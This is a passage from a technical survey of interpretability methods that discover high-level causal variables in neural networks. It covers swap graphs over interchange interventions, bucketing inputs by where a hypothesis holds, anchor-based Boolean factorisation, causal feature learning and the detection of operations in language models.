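He found groups in the weighted graph with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm that moves points between groups and merges groups as long as this increases the weight of the edges inside them relative to what chance would produce. He then compared the groups with features of the sentences, such as the name the model should output. He measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two divisions of the inputs agree completely and about 0 if they agree no more than random divisions would.

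Researchers had already found out much about how GPT-2 Small does this task, so Variengien could check whether the graphs recovered those findings. He also studied a second model with the same architecture.

| What the swap copies | What the groups had in common |
|---|---|
| Output of head 9.9, which copies the right name | The name to be copied |
| Queries of head 9.9, which determine where it looks | Which of the two names came first |
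| Output of head 8.6, which steers the later heads | Which name came first and, within that, the repeated name |
| Output of head 8.3 in the second model | Gender of the repeated name |

The first three rows agree with what earlier researchers had found by designing a separate set of sentences for each hypothesis, but the last was new. The graph for head 8.3 had two clear clusters that didn't match any feature Variengien had in mind, and he realised they were split by gender only after reading the sentences in each. He then found that head 9.7 in GPT-2 Small, which earlier work had described poorly, also divided the sentences by gender. The task doesn't require gender, so a researcher testing hypotheses one by one would have had little reason to look for it. This is a modest example of swaps revealing a semantic category that nobody had proposed for that component.

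#### Larger models

Variengien made a graph for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, and compared the groups in each graph with eight features he had defined. In all four models, the groups for some heads matched the name the model had to output, and the groups for others matched the order of the names, the repeated name or its gender. But many components in the two largest models matched none of the eight features well. The groups for different MLPs often resembled each other more than they resembled any feature, and he could not say what those groups represented.

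Two further experiments tested whether the groups reflected how the models work. In one, he replaced each component's activation with one from a random member of the same group. This did less damage than the same procedure with groups formed by clustering similar activations when the groups were large, and about the same damage when they were small. Swaps may therefore reveal something about how a model uses its activations that the similarity between activations alone does not.

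In the other experiment, he swapped activations between groups to make the model choose the wrong name. In GPT-2 Small, the right name's logit was normally 3.8 higher than the wrong name's, but after the swaps it was 2.9 lower. In three of the four models, changing fewer than 3% of the heads was enough to make the wrong name more likely, though the reversal was weaker in the larger models. Components linked to name order and to the repeated name had more influence than those linked to gender.

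### Dividing the inputs by where a hypothesis works

A graph of swaps can also record whether each swap has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Earlier studies of inference models looked for cliques in such graphs, which are sets of inputs where every swap gives the predicted answer. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out that this is too rigid, because one failed swap excludes an input from a set even if all its other swaps work. They weighted each edge 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the swap succeeded in neither, one or both directions, and looked for the largest sets whose average weight was above a threshold.

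Different high-level models can explain different inputs. For GPT-2 Small trained on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, two candidate models each explained fewer than half of the inputs without error, but a combination of the two explained 88%. The researchers had to write all the candidate models beforehand.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with only one rough hypothesis and use its failures to improve it. They call two inputs $i$ and $j$ *interchange-consistent* if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. For a variable $X$ paired with region $A$, this means

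$$\mathcal{L}_{A \leftarrow j}(i) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow j}(i) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_{A \leftarrow i}(j) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow i}(j).$$

If the high-level model has several variables, the condition must hold for each. An edge here therefore means that the hypothesis predicts the swaps correctly, even when the correct prediction is that the answer changes. Edges in Variengien's graphs have a different meaning. Inputs in the same group, or *bucket*, can have different values of the variable.

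The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a region for the variable, with DAS or by copying whole activations. An IIA above chance but well below 100% is a reason to continue.
3. Run all the swaps, build the graph and divide it into buckets.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of new inputs, either from features that a person has labelled or from sparse autoencoder features at the site.

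In step 3, a bucket is a *quasi-clique*, a set of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible edges exist. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 pairs can fail. Finding the largest such set exactly is too slow, so the algorithm starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. It repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of edges highest, and stops when any addition would lower it below 98%. It keeps the largest resulting set as a bucket, removes its inputs and searches again. The inputs left at the end form their own bucket.

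#### Recovering missing variables in a logic task

Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small to judge sequences of six symbols. The right answer depends on three comparisons: $o_1$ is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, $o_2$ if the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ if the second and fourth match. The answer is

$$o_5 = o_4 \lor o_3, \quad \text{where } o_4 = o_1 \land o_2.$$

Here $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The model was right 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy doesn't show which formula it computes, because other formulas, such as $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, give the same answers.

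The researchers' first hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer $o_5$. DAS located it almost perfectly at the end of the input, as expected, but also found an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph for this site split into two buckets. Swaps within each bucket usually gave the predicted answer, while swaps between them often didn't. $o_4$ was always false in one bucket and always true in the other.

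This pattern makes sense if the site carries only $o_3$. After a swap, the network would then combine the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$. The hypothesis assumes that the site carries the whole answer, so it predicts the source's answer, which combines the source's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$. These agree if the source's $o_3$ is true or if the two inputs have the same $o_4$. Each comparison is true half the time, so $o_4$ is true a quarter of the time if the comparisons are independent, and two random inputs have the same $o_4$ with probability 10/16. The expected IIA is

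$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81,$$

which is close to the observed figure. An IIA of 0.78 might have looked like a noisy version of the right hypothesis, but the failures were systematic.

Li and colleagues then made $o_4$ a variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found an almost perfect site for $o_4$ and a weaker one in layer 5. In the graph for the weaker site, $o_1$ was always false in one bucket, which suggested splitting $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. In two rounds, they recovered the formula's structure from a hypothesis that contained only its output.

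The buckets show which distinction the hypothesis lacks, but not whether the site carries it. In the first round, the buckets differed in $o_4$, but a separate DAS search located $o_3$ at the site. In the second, the buckets differed in $o_1$, and DAS located $o_1$ there. The researchers knew the formula, so they could check each bucket against $o_1$ to $o_4$. If the inputs were sentences, someone would have to notice what those in each bucket had in common.

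#### Retrieving an item from a list

To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to find the name that goes with "pie". Earlier studies suggested that models do this by position. "Pie" is in the second clause, so the answer is the second name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this explanation fails in the middle of long lists. In lists of 20 clauses, position determined Gemma 2 2B's answer at the start and end, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer.

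Li and colleagues tested whether their method could find this limit by itself. They gave the same model lists of ten clauses like "John fills a cup with beer", and copied the whole activation at the last token after layer 15. They hypothesized that this activation carries the position of the clause the prompt is about. Among 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs had an edge. One bucket contained mainly prompts about the first three clauses or the last one, and the other contained mainly prompts about the fourth to ninth. This matches the earlier finding, which required measuring the swaps separately for each position.

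On new prompts, a classifier that used only the clause's position selected a set in which 81% of pairs had an edge and IIA was 90%. For a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features, the figures were 97% and 98%. The boundary therefore depends on more than position, though the researchers don't identify what else matters.

#### The language of a city

The third experiment used RAVEL's questions about cities to look for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or other attributes. The method was a version of DAS trained to change the chosen attribute and leave the others unchanged. On held-out pairs, its IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had an edge. The graph gave one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities usually failed.

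Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. The buckets are weak evidence that it separates those languages, because cities that share a language would form buckets even if the subspace had no effect on the answer.

To avoid this problem, Geiger, Richardson and Potts required every clique to contain both values of the variable. The buckets in the list experiment meet this requirement because they contain prompts about different positions. In the first round of the logic task, only the bucket with $o_4$ false meets it, because the answer is always true when $o_4$ is true. In the second round, the bucket with $o_1$ false does not meet it, because $o_4$ is always false when $o_1$ is false. In the city experiment, the low IIA between languages shows that the subspace fails to transfer them, but not that it carries English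 or Spanish. A classifier predicted a city's bucket from sparse autoencoder features with 90% accuracy, but that could simply mean the activation contains the city's language, whether or not the model uses the subspace to answer.

### The cost of testing every pair

With $n$ inputs, there are $n(n-1)$ swaps to run at each site. That is 9,900 for 100 inputs, about 260,000 for the 512 prompts in the list experiment, and about 10 billion for 100,000 passages of ordinary text. Geiger, Richardson and Potts built a complete graph for only one of their 36 sites, because all 36 would have taken more than 250 million swaps.

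This is a serious obstacle to finding unknown distinctions. A distinction that matters in 1% of sentences would affect about five out of 500 randomly chosen ones, too few to form a convincing group. Variengien suggests estimating the effects of swaps from gradients, which would take much less computation. The classifier in Li and colleagues' method also helps because it can assign new inputs to buckets without further swaps, but it can only use buckets found in the first sample.

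### When the groups overlap

Members of a category are all alike in some respect, so if P belongs with Q and Q with R, then P belongs with R. Swaps don't guarantee this. Suppose again that the site in the logic task carries only $o_3$, and take three inputs:

| Input | $o_4$ | $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| P | false | false |
| Q | false | true |
| R | true | true |

P and Q share an edge because they have the same $o_4$, and Q and R share one because $o_3$ is true in both. P and R don't, because copying from P into R leaves the answer true, while the hypothesis predicts that it becomes false, as in P. Q could therefore be grouped with either P or R. The inputs with $o_4$ false form one clique, and those with $o_3$ true form another. The algorithm chooses the first because it contains three quarters of the inputs rather than half, but with a different mixture of inputs it might have chosen the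 second.

Graded distinctions cause a similar problem. If sentences with "and" vary continuously in how closely the two events are connected, each sentence might be interchangeable with its neighbours while those at the two ends are not interchangeable with each other. An algorithm would still divide the sentences somewhere, and the groups could look like two separate uses of the word.

Research on causal feature learning avoids overlapping categories by defining them differently. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) puts images in the same class if they have the same causal effect on a behaviour. Having the same effect is transitive, so the classes can't overlap. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) likewise groups observations only if they give every outcome the same probability.

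To adapt this to swaps, a researcher could test whether copying from either of two inputs has the same effect on every base, rather than whether the two inputs can exchange activations with each other. In the logic task, the effect of a source depends only on its $o_3$, so this test would group inputs by the value the site carries, whereas the buckets grouped them by what the hypothesis had left out. With real activations, the effects would never match exactly, so the researcher would still need a threshold or a clustering method.

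### Groups that reflect words or the choice of output

Sentences can be interchangeable because they share words, as the narrow range of nouns in BERT's largest clique suggested. Each group for head 9.9 corresponded to one name. Variengien also noticed a set of sentences in the middle of that graph that didn't fit the names. They all contained "bone", though some other sentences with "bone" were outside the set. He had limited the data to five names because groups are easier to see when a variable has few values. With ordinary text, a site that carries the current word could produce thousands of tiny groups that hide any broader category.

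The groups also depend on what counts as a change in the output. In Variengien's example, a component stores the sum of two numbers, but the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Swapping a sum of 4 for a sum of 10 does not change the output, so the graph shows two groups even though the component stores many values. Similarly, a site that carries a person's occupation might seem to carry only animacy if the experimenter measured only whether the next word refers to a person.

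Measuring the whole output reduces this risk. For head 9.9, the groups were clear when Variengien compared the probabilities of all next words, but much less clear when he compared only the difference between the two names' logits. However, measuring the whole output also includes effects unrelated to the distinction of interest. For example, a swap at "and" might leave the choice between a full stop and "the" unchanged but make "kitchen" more likely than "garden", and the graph would then group the sentences by topic.

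## Learning the high-level model from the network's causal structure

A graph of swaps can reveal one distinction at one site. A more ambitious method would learn a whole high-level model from measurements of the network, including the model's variables, the units that carry each variable and the causal links between them. For inferences like the one from "rose" to "flower", it would have to identify a noun relation that the network computes, and show that this relation and negation together determine the answer, without anyone proposing either variable beforehand.

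In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar show that the high-level model can in principle be learned from a network's causal structure if the network's units influence each other only through a few hidden factors.

### Units linked through a few factors

Let $A$ be the matrix of direct effects among $n$ units, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if unit $i$ directly affects unit $j$ and 0 otherwise. Saulus and colleagues assume that every such effect passes through one of $m$ factors, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. Each factor summarises the activations of its input units and passes the result to its output units.

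Two smaller matrices describe the factors. $Q_{ik}$ is 1 if unit $i$ is an input to factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is an output of factor $k$. Unit $i$ then affects unit $j$ exactly when some factor has $i$ as an input and $j$ as an output:

$$A = Q \diamond R^\top, \qquad A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \left( Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk} \right).$$

This is a *Boolean factorisation* of $A$. It also gives the links in the high-level model, because one factor causes another if some unit is an output of the first and an input to the second.

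#### How anchors reveal the factors

Several pairs of $Q$ and $R$ can produce the same $A$. To rule out the alternatives, the researchers assume that every factor has at least one *in-anchor*, a unit that is an input to only that factor, and at least one *out-anchor*, a unit that is an output of only that factor. They don't need to know in advance which units are anchors.

Take an invented network with five units, $a$ to $e$. Nothing affects $a$ or $b$, and $d$ and $e$ affect nothing, so the table leaves out their empty columns and rows:

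| | affects $c$ | affects $d$ | affects $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An in-anchor feeds only one factor, so its row lists exactly that factor's outputs. The row of a unit that feeds two factors combines the outputs of both, so it must contain a smaller row, that of an in-anchor. The in-anchors are therefore the units whose rows contain no smaller non-empty row. Here the in-anchors are $a$ and $c$, so one factor has the outputs $c$ and $d$, and the other has $d$ and $e$.

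The same reasoning applies to the columns. The column for $d$ contains the other two, so $c$ and $e$ are the out-anchors. Their columns show that one factor has the inputs $a$ and $b$, and the other has $b$ and $c$.

The last step is to match the inputs with the outputs. Since $a$ affects $c$ but not $e$, the row for $a$ belongs with the column for $c$. The first factor therefore has inputs $a$ and $b$ and outputs $c$ and $d$, and the second has inputs $b$ and $c$ and outputs $d$ and $e$. Unit $c$ is an output of the first factor and an input to the second, so the first factor causes the second.

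Unit $b$ feeds both factors, which constructive abstraction would not allow. Under that stricter definition, every unit that belongs to a factor would have to be an anchor.

Some matrices have no factorisation with both in-anchors and out-anchors. Suppose three sending units each affect two of three receiving units, and each leaves out a different one. A factorisation with one factor per sending unit lacks out-anchors, and a factorisation with one factor per receiving unit lacks in-anchors, though both produce the same links.

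### What the theorems guarantee

If the units interact only through the factors, and each factor is a fixed function of its inputs with no noise of its own, then the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the network for any distribution of inputs, even without anchors.

The interventions in this theorem differ from those in an interchange experiment. In the example, fixing unit $c$ replaces one of the second factor's inputs with a constant, but does not set the factor itself, which also depends on $b$. The theorem therefore covers interventions on units, but does not provide a way to give a factor a chosen value.

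Further theorems concern what the data can reveal:

- *The links between units.* Unlimited data determine $A$ if every factor has at least two inputs, no unmeasured variable affects two units, and the statistical dependencies among the units match their causal links. This result comes from earlier work by Lopez and colleagues.
- *The factors' inputs and outputs.* If every factor has both kinds of anchor, the factorisation of $A$ is unique except for the order in which we number the factors.
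- *The factors' values.* The data determine these only up to relabelling. A factor that is 1 for animate nouns and 0 for inanimate ones could equally be 0 and 1, or 7 and −2, as long as the functions that use it change to match. For factors that take any real value, the remaining freedom is a change of scale and zero point, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, if the factors are linear functions of the units or the units are linear functions of the factors.

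Anchors therefore exclude mixtures of factors, such as those produced by rotating the axes, but they don't supply names or units of measurement.

A final theorem covers imperfect fits. If the learned functions are smooth enough, the high-level model's average error is at most a fixed multiple of the error in predicting the units, after allowing for a constant. The multiple can be large because errors can grow along a chain of factors.

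### Fitting the model

In practice, nobody gives the method $A$. It learns the links and functions together:

1. The researcher chooses the units and the number of factors, records the units on many inputs, and usually repeats this with some units fixed at other values.
2. For every pair of a unit and a factor, the method learns how likely the unit is to be an input to the factor, an output of it, or neither.
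3. It also learns one function that computes each factor from its inputs and another that predicts each unit from the factors. Either can be linear or a small neural network.
4. Gradient descent adjusts all of these to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The constraints are that the graph has no cycles, has few links, and has an in-anchor and an out-anchor for every factor.
5. At the end, the method rounds each link to its most likely option.

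The constraint on in-anchors uses a score for each unit and factor,

$$s_{ik} = Q_{ik} \prod_{\ell \neq k} (1 - Q_{i\ell}),$$

where the entries of $Q$ can lie between 0 and 1 during training. With two factors, a unit with $Q$ values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81 as an in-anchor of the first. For each factor, these scores must add up to at least 0.99 over all units.

### Tests with known answers

Saulus and colleagues first generated artificial systems that had 16 to 128 units and 3 to 8 factors and satisfied the anchor condition. They used five random graphs for each setting, fitted the model to each graph at least 60 times, and kept the fit that best predicted held-out data among those that met the constraints.

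In the 13 settings where theory predicts recovery up to scale and zero point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect recovery. As a baseline, the researchers randomly rotated the true factors in six of these settings and compared the results with the originals. These random mixtures still had correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, while the learned factors in the same settings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The learned factors were therefore closer to the true ones than the random mixtures were, though only slightly in some settings.

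When both sets of functions were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. A drop is expected in theory, because even a correct factor may have a non-linear relation to the true one. A measure that allows for non-linear relations gave 0.70 with 16 units and 0.79 with 64.

In one linear setting with 64 units, the method did about as well without any interventions in its training data (0.83) as with them (0.81). This is encouraging for larger networks, where interventions take a lot of computation, but the test systems were built to satisfy the method's assumptions.

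#### Divisibility by six

The only test on trained networks used five small ones that classified numbers below one million by whether they were divisible by six. Each had 96 hidden units in three layers of 32 and was almost perfectly accurate. The researchers recorded 200,000 ordinary runs. They also fixed each unit in turn, on 500 inputs, at a value it had taken on some other input, which amounts to an interchange intervention on a single unit with a random source.

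A person would probably check divisibility by 2 and by 3, perhaps summing the digits to check for 3. The researchers compared three learned factors with these concepts and with divisibility by 6, using divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. On the measure that allows for curved relations, the average was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls.

The scores for individual concepts are less impressive:

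| Concept | Best score |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |

These scores average only 0.48 over the four expected concepts, so the overall figure of 0.72 apparently doesn't weight them equally. The networks clearly represent whether a number is even. Divisibility by six is the answer to the task, and the sum of the digits scored about the same as a control. Divisibility by five may have scored above the other controls because, like evenness, it depends on the last digit. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score would not mean the method had failed if the network solved the task in an unexpected way, which it might. The experiment can't settle whether this happened, because there is no independent account of what the networks compute.

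The networks also don't fit the assumptions. Every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next, so the literal matrix has just two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring layers. The method can find something more meaningful only by ignoring many weak but real links. The input digits affect all 32 units in the first layer but are not among the 96 variables, so those units have unmeasured common causes.

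The researchers did not change the learned factors to see whether the networks' answers changed as predicted, and they did not test a language model. The theory also assumes that the number of factors is known, and they leave open what happens when the chosen number is wrong.

### Other ways to narrow the choice

Anchors are one response to the problem that many high-level models fit the same network. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, Zhu, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) instead choose, among the models that predict interventions consistently, the one whose variables capture most of the variation in the low-level system. This criterion excludes trivial solutions, and the researchers compare it to principal component analysis. Their setting is narrower than that of Saulus and colleagues because it requires linear models, interventions that shift a variable by some amount, and units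 that each belong to at most one factor.

Favouring directions with more variation may also be a poor way to find meaning. In CausalGym, the direction of greatest variation had a much weaker effect on grammar than a probe's direction did. A two-way distinction such as animacy could account for little of the variation at a site and still determine the next word.

Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026), in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, start with some of the high-level variables, such as a cause and an effect, and learn the missing ones. If low-level variables affect both given variables by separate routes, the high-level model has a hidden common cause. Their algorithm lists every set of new variables that would remove it and has no unnecessary members. These sets can differ in size, and the algorithm uses data to choose among them. Two low-level variables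 can belong to the same new variable only if their effects on the given ones are proportional. For example, if $u$ contributes 2 to one given variable and 4 to the other, while $v$ contributes 1 and 2, the single variable $2u + v$ can replace both $u$ and $v$. If $v$ contributed 1 and 3, no single variable could replace both.

This method would suit a linguist who knows which inputs and outputs matter but not what comes between them. However, it needs the complete low-level graph and linear mechanisms, and some sets of named variables have no valid extension. The researchers tested it only on synthetic data.

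#### Causal feature learning

In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) addressed a related problem outside interpretability. Their earlier paper, *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, grouped images by their effect on a behaviour that the researcher had specified. In the later paper, they also learned the categories of effects. Two inputs belong to the same category if every output is as likely after one as after the other, and two outputs do if they are as likely as each other after any given input.

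They tested this on a simulated population of 100 neurons shown 10,000 images. A horizontal bar caused a pulse of activity in half the neurons with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar caused a rhythm in the same half with the same probability. The other half often produced a rhythm regardless of the image. The method estimated the probability of each response to each image, then clustered the rows and columns of the resulting table. It recovered four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and four kinds of response, and correctly ignored the unrelated rhythm. A second algorithm can then separate the effects of the two bars.

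For language models, the most useful result may be a theorem by Chalupka and colleagues. They prove that, except in special cases, groups based on ordinary observation never combine inputs that have different causal effects, though they may split one causal category into several groups. A researcher can therefore group inputs by observation, intervene on one member of each group, and merge the groups with the same effect. Applied to activations, this could replace millions of swaps with a few per group, if the first grouping is accurate.

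Unlike the method with anchors, causal feature learning finds categories of cause and effect on either side of one link, not a chain of variables inside the system.

### Finding operations in language models

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) look for *operations*, rules that turn one internal state into another. Suppose a prompt contains a table of people and a question about the first person's job. A model could answer by selecting a record and then loading the requested field, operations the researchers call SELECT and LOAD.

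To test an operation, they install a value $z$ in the activations at one site, let the model run to a later site, and read the value there. If $W$ writes a value into the activations, $T$ is the model's own computation between the sites, and $R$ reads the result, a proposed rule $O$ should satisfy

$$R\big(T(W(z))\big) \approx O(z).$$

This resembles the condition for causal abstraction, applied to one step of the computation.

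#### Tests in transformers with known programs

The researchers first used transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs. They took 12 unlabelled examples of operations that rearrange a sequence and, for every pair, compared the error of one shared linear map with that of two separate maps. If both examples perform the same operation, sharing a map should not increase the error. This test classified all 66 pairs correctly and recovered the six true operations. Comparing which attention heads the examples used classified only 33 pairs correctly, because the same operation can run on different components.

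They also compared transformers that behaved identically but differed inside. Later layers used the state under study in some transformers and a duplicate of it in the others. Changing the state under study had the predicted effect in all 64 cases where later layers used it and in none where they used the duplicate, so the test distinguished information that a network uses from an unused copy.

#### Looking up a record

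In Qwen2.5 14B, Chen and colleagues studied prompts that ask for one of four fields from either the first or the last record. They gave their procedure the eight resulting states without labels, and it tried all 840 ways of arranging them in a grid of two rows and four columns. For each arrangement, it fitted

$$z_{ij} \approx \mu + a_i + b_j,$$

where $a_i$ depends only on the row and $b_j$ only on the column. If the arrangement is right, changing the record should move the activation by about the same amount whichever field the prompt requests. The best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best, and it matched the true records and fields exactly.

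Swapping the intermediate state from a source prompt into a base prompt then showed what the state contains. The source question was about Alice's job, and the base question was about Bob's city, with a different table. After the swap, the model gave Alice's city from the base's table. The state therefore identifies a record, since copying the source's answer would have given a job. The swap had this effect every time in Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 12B, and 83% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B.

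The researchers also checked that the models normally use the identified subspaces. In Qwen and Gemma, swapping only an operation's subspace switched the answer 89% to 99% of the time, while swapping everything outside that subspace did so at most 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence against a dormant pathway, because the model's ordinary route would then lie outside the subspace.

#### Combining operations

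Finally, they combined LOAD, ADD and COMPARE, three operations learned on separate tasks. The new task was to look up a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the total with a threshold. The researchers learned how to read each operation's result and pass it to another operation without using examples of the new task.

The chain was right 81% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma. When COMPARE was given the model's own internal state for the correct input, accuracy was 90% in Qwen and 80% in Gemma. Both models were right about a third of the time when they answered directly and 100% of the time when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen's chain was always right when one number was larger, but only 42% of the time when the two were equal. The chain's success is evidence that the operations can exchange values, but an external program invoked each operation, so it is not evidence that the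 model runs the whole chain by itself.

#### What the researchers had already chosen

The grid search relied on the researchers' categories, although it did not use the labels. The researchers had designed prompts that combined two selectors with four fields, and they set the search to find a grid of that shape. They also chose tasks with clear intermediate steps. There is much stronger evidence that the models use these operations than that the method could discover an operation nobody had thought of.

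The search would also become harder with more categories. Twelve states in a three-by-four grid have 3,326,400 arrangements. Ordinary sentences don't come in grids, and a researcher who doesn't know the categories can't average the activations for each one.

### What a search for meaning would require

The method with anchors comes closer to discovering unknown variables, but it would need several changes to find a distinction such as the two uses of "and" in a language model.

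The method would have to work with something other than single units, because language models often spread a distinction over many units, and a unit tied to just one factor may not exist. Features from a sparse autoencoder, or subspaces found by neighbour distance minimisation, might be better variables. The results would then depend on whether those methods had separated the distinction from everything else.

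It would also have to handle many more variables. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 values after each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 at a single word position. Fixing each of them on 500 inputs, as in the divisibility experiment, would take about 4.6 million runs. Other word positions would add more variables, and a position's role changes from sentence to sentence. Observing many sentences and intervening only on promising groups, as in causal feature learning, could limit the search.

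The choice of what to predict matters as much as the scale. A model with few factors fits best when those factors explain the most common sources of variation, such as the current word or its position. Including a factor for a distinction that affects one sentence in a hundred would barely improve the fit. Adding the next-word probabilities to the measurements and giving them more weight would favour factors that influence the output, but it could also produce factors that merely encode the next word.

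Grammatical number would make a good first test, because researchers have already located it with labels. They could hide the labels, run the search with several numbers of factors, and see whether one factor consistently separates singular from plural subjects. They could then copy that factor's value between new sentences and use the learned high-level model to predict each answer.
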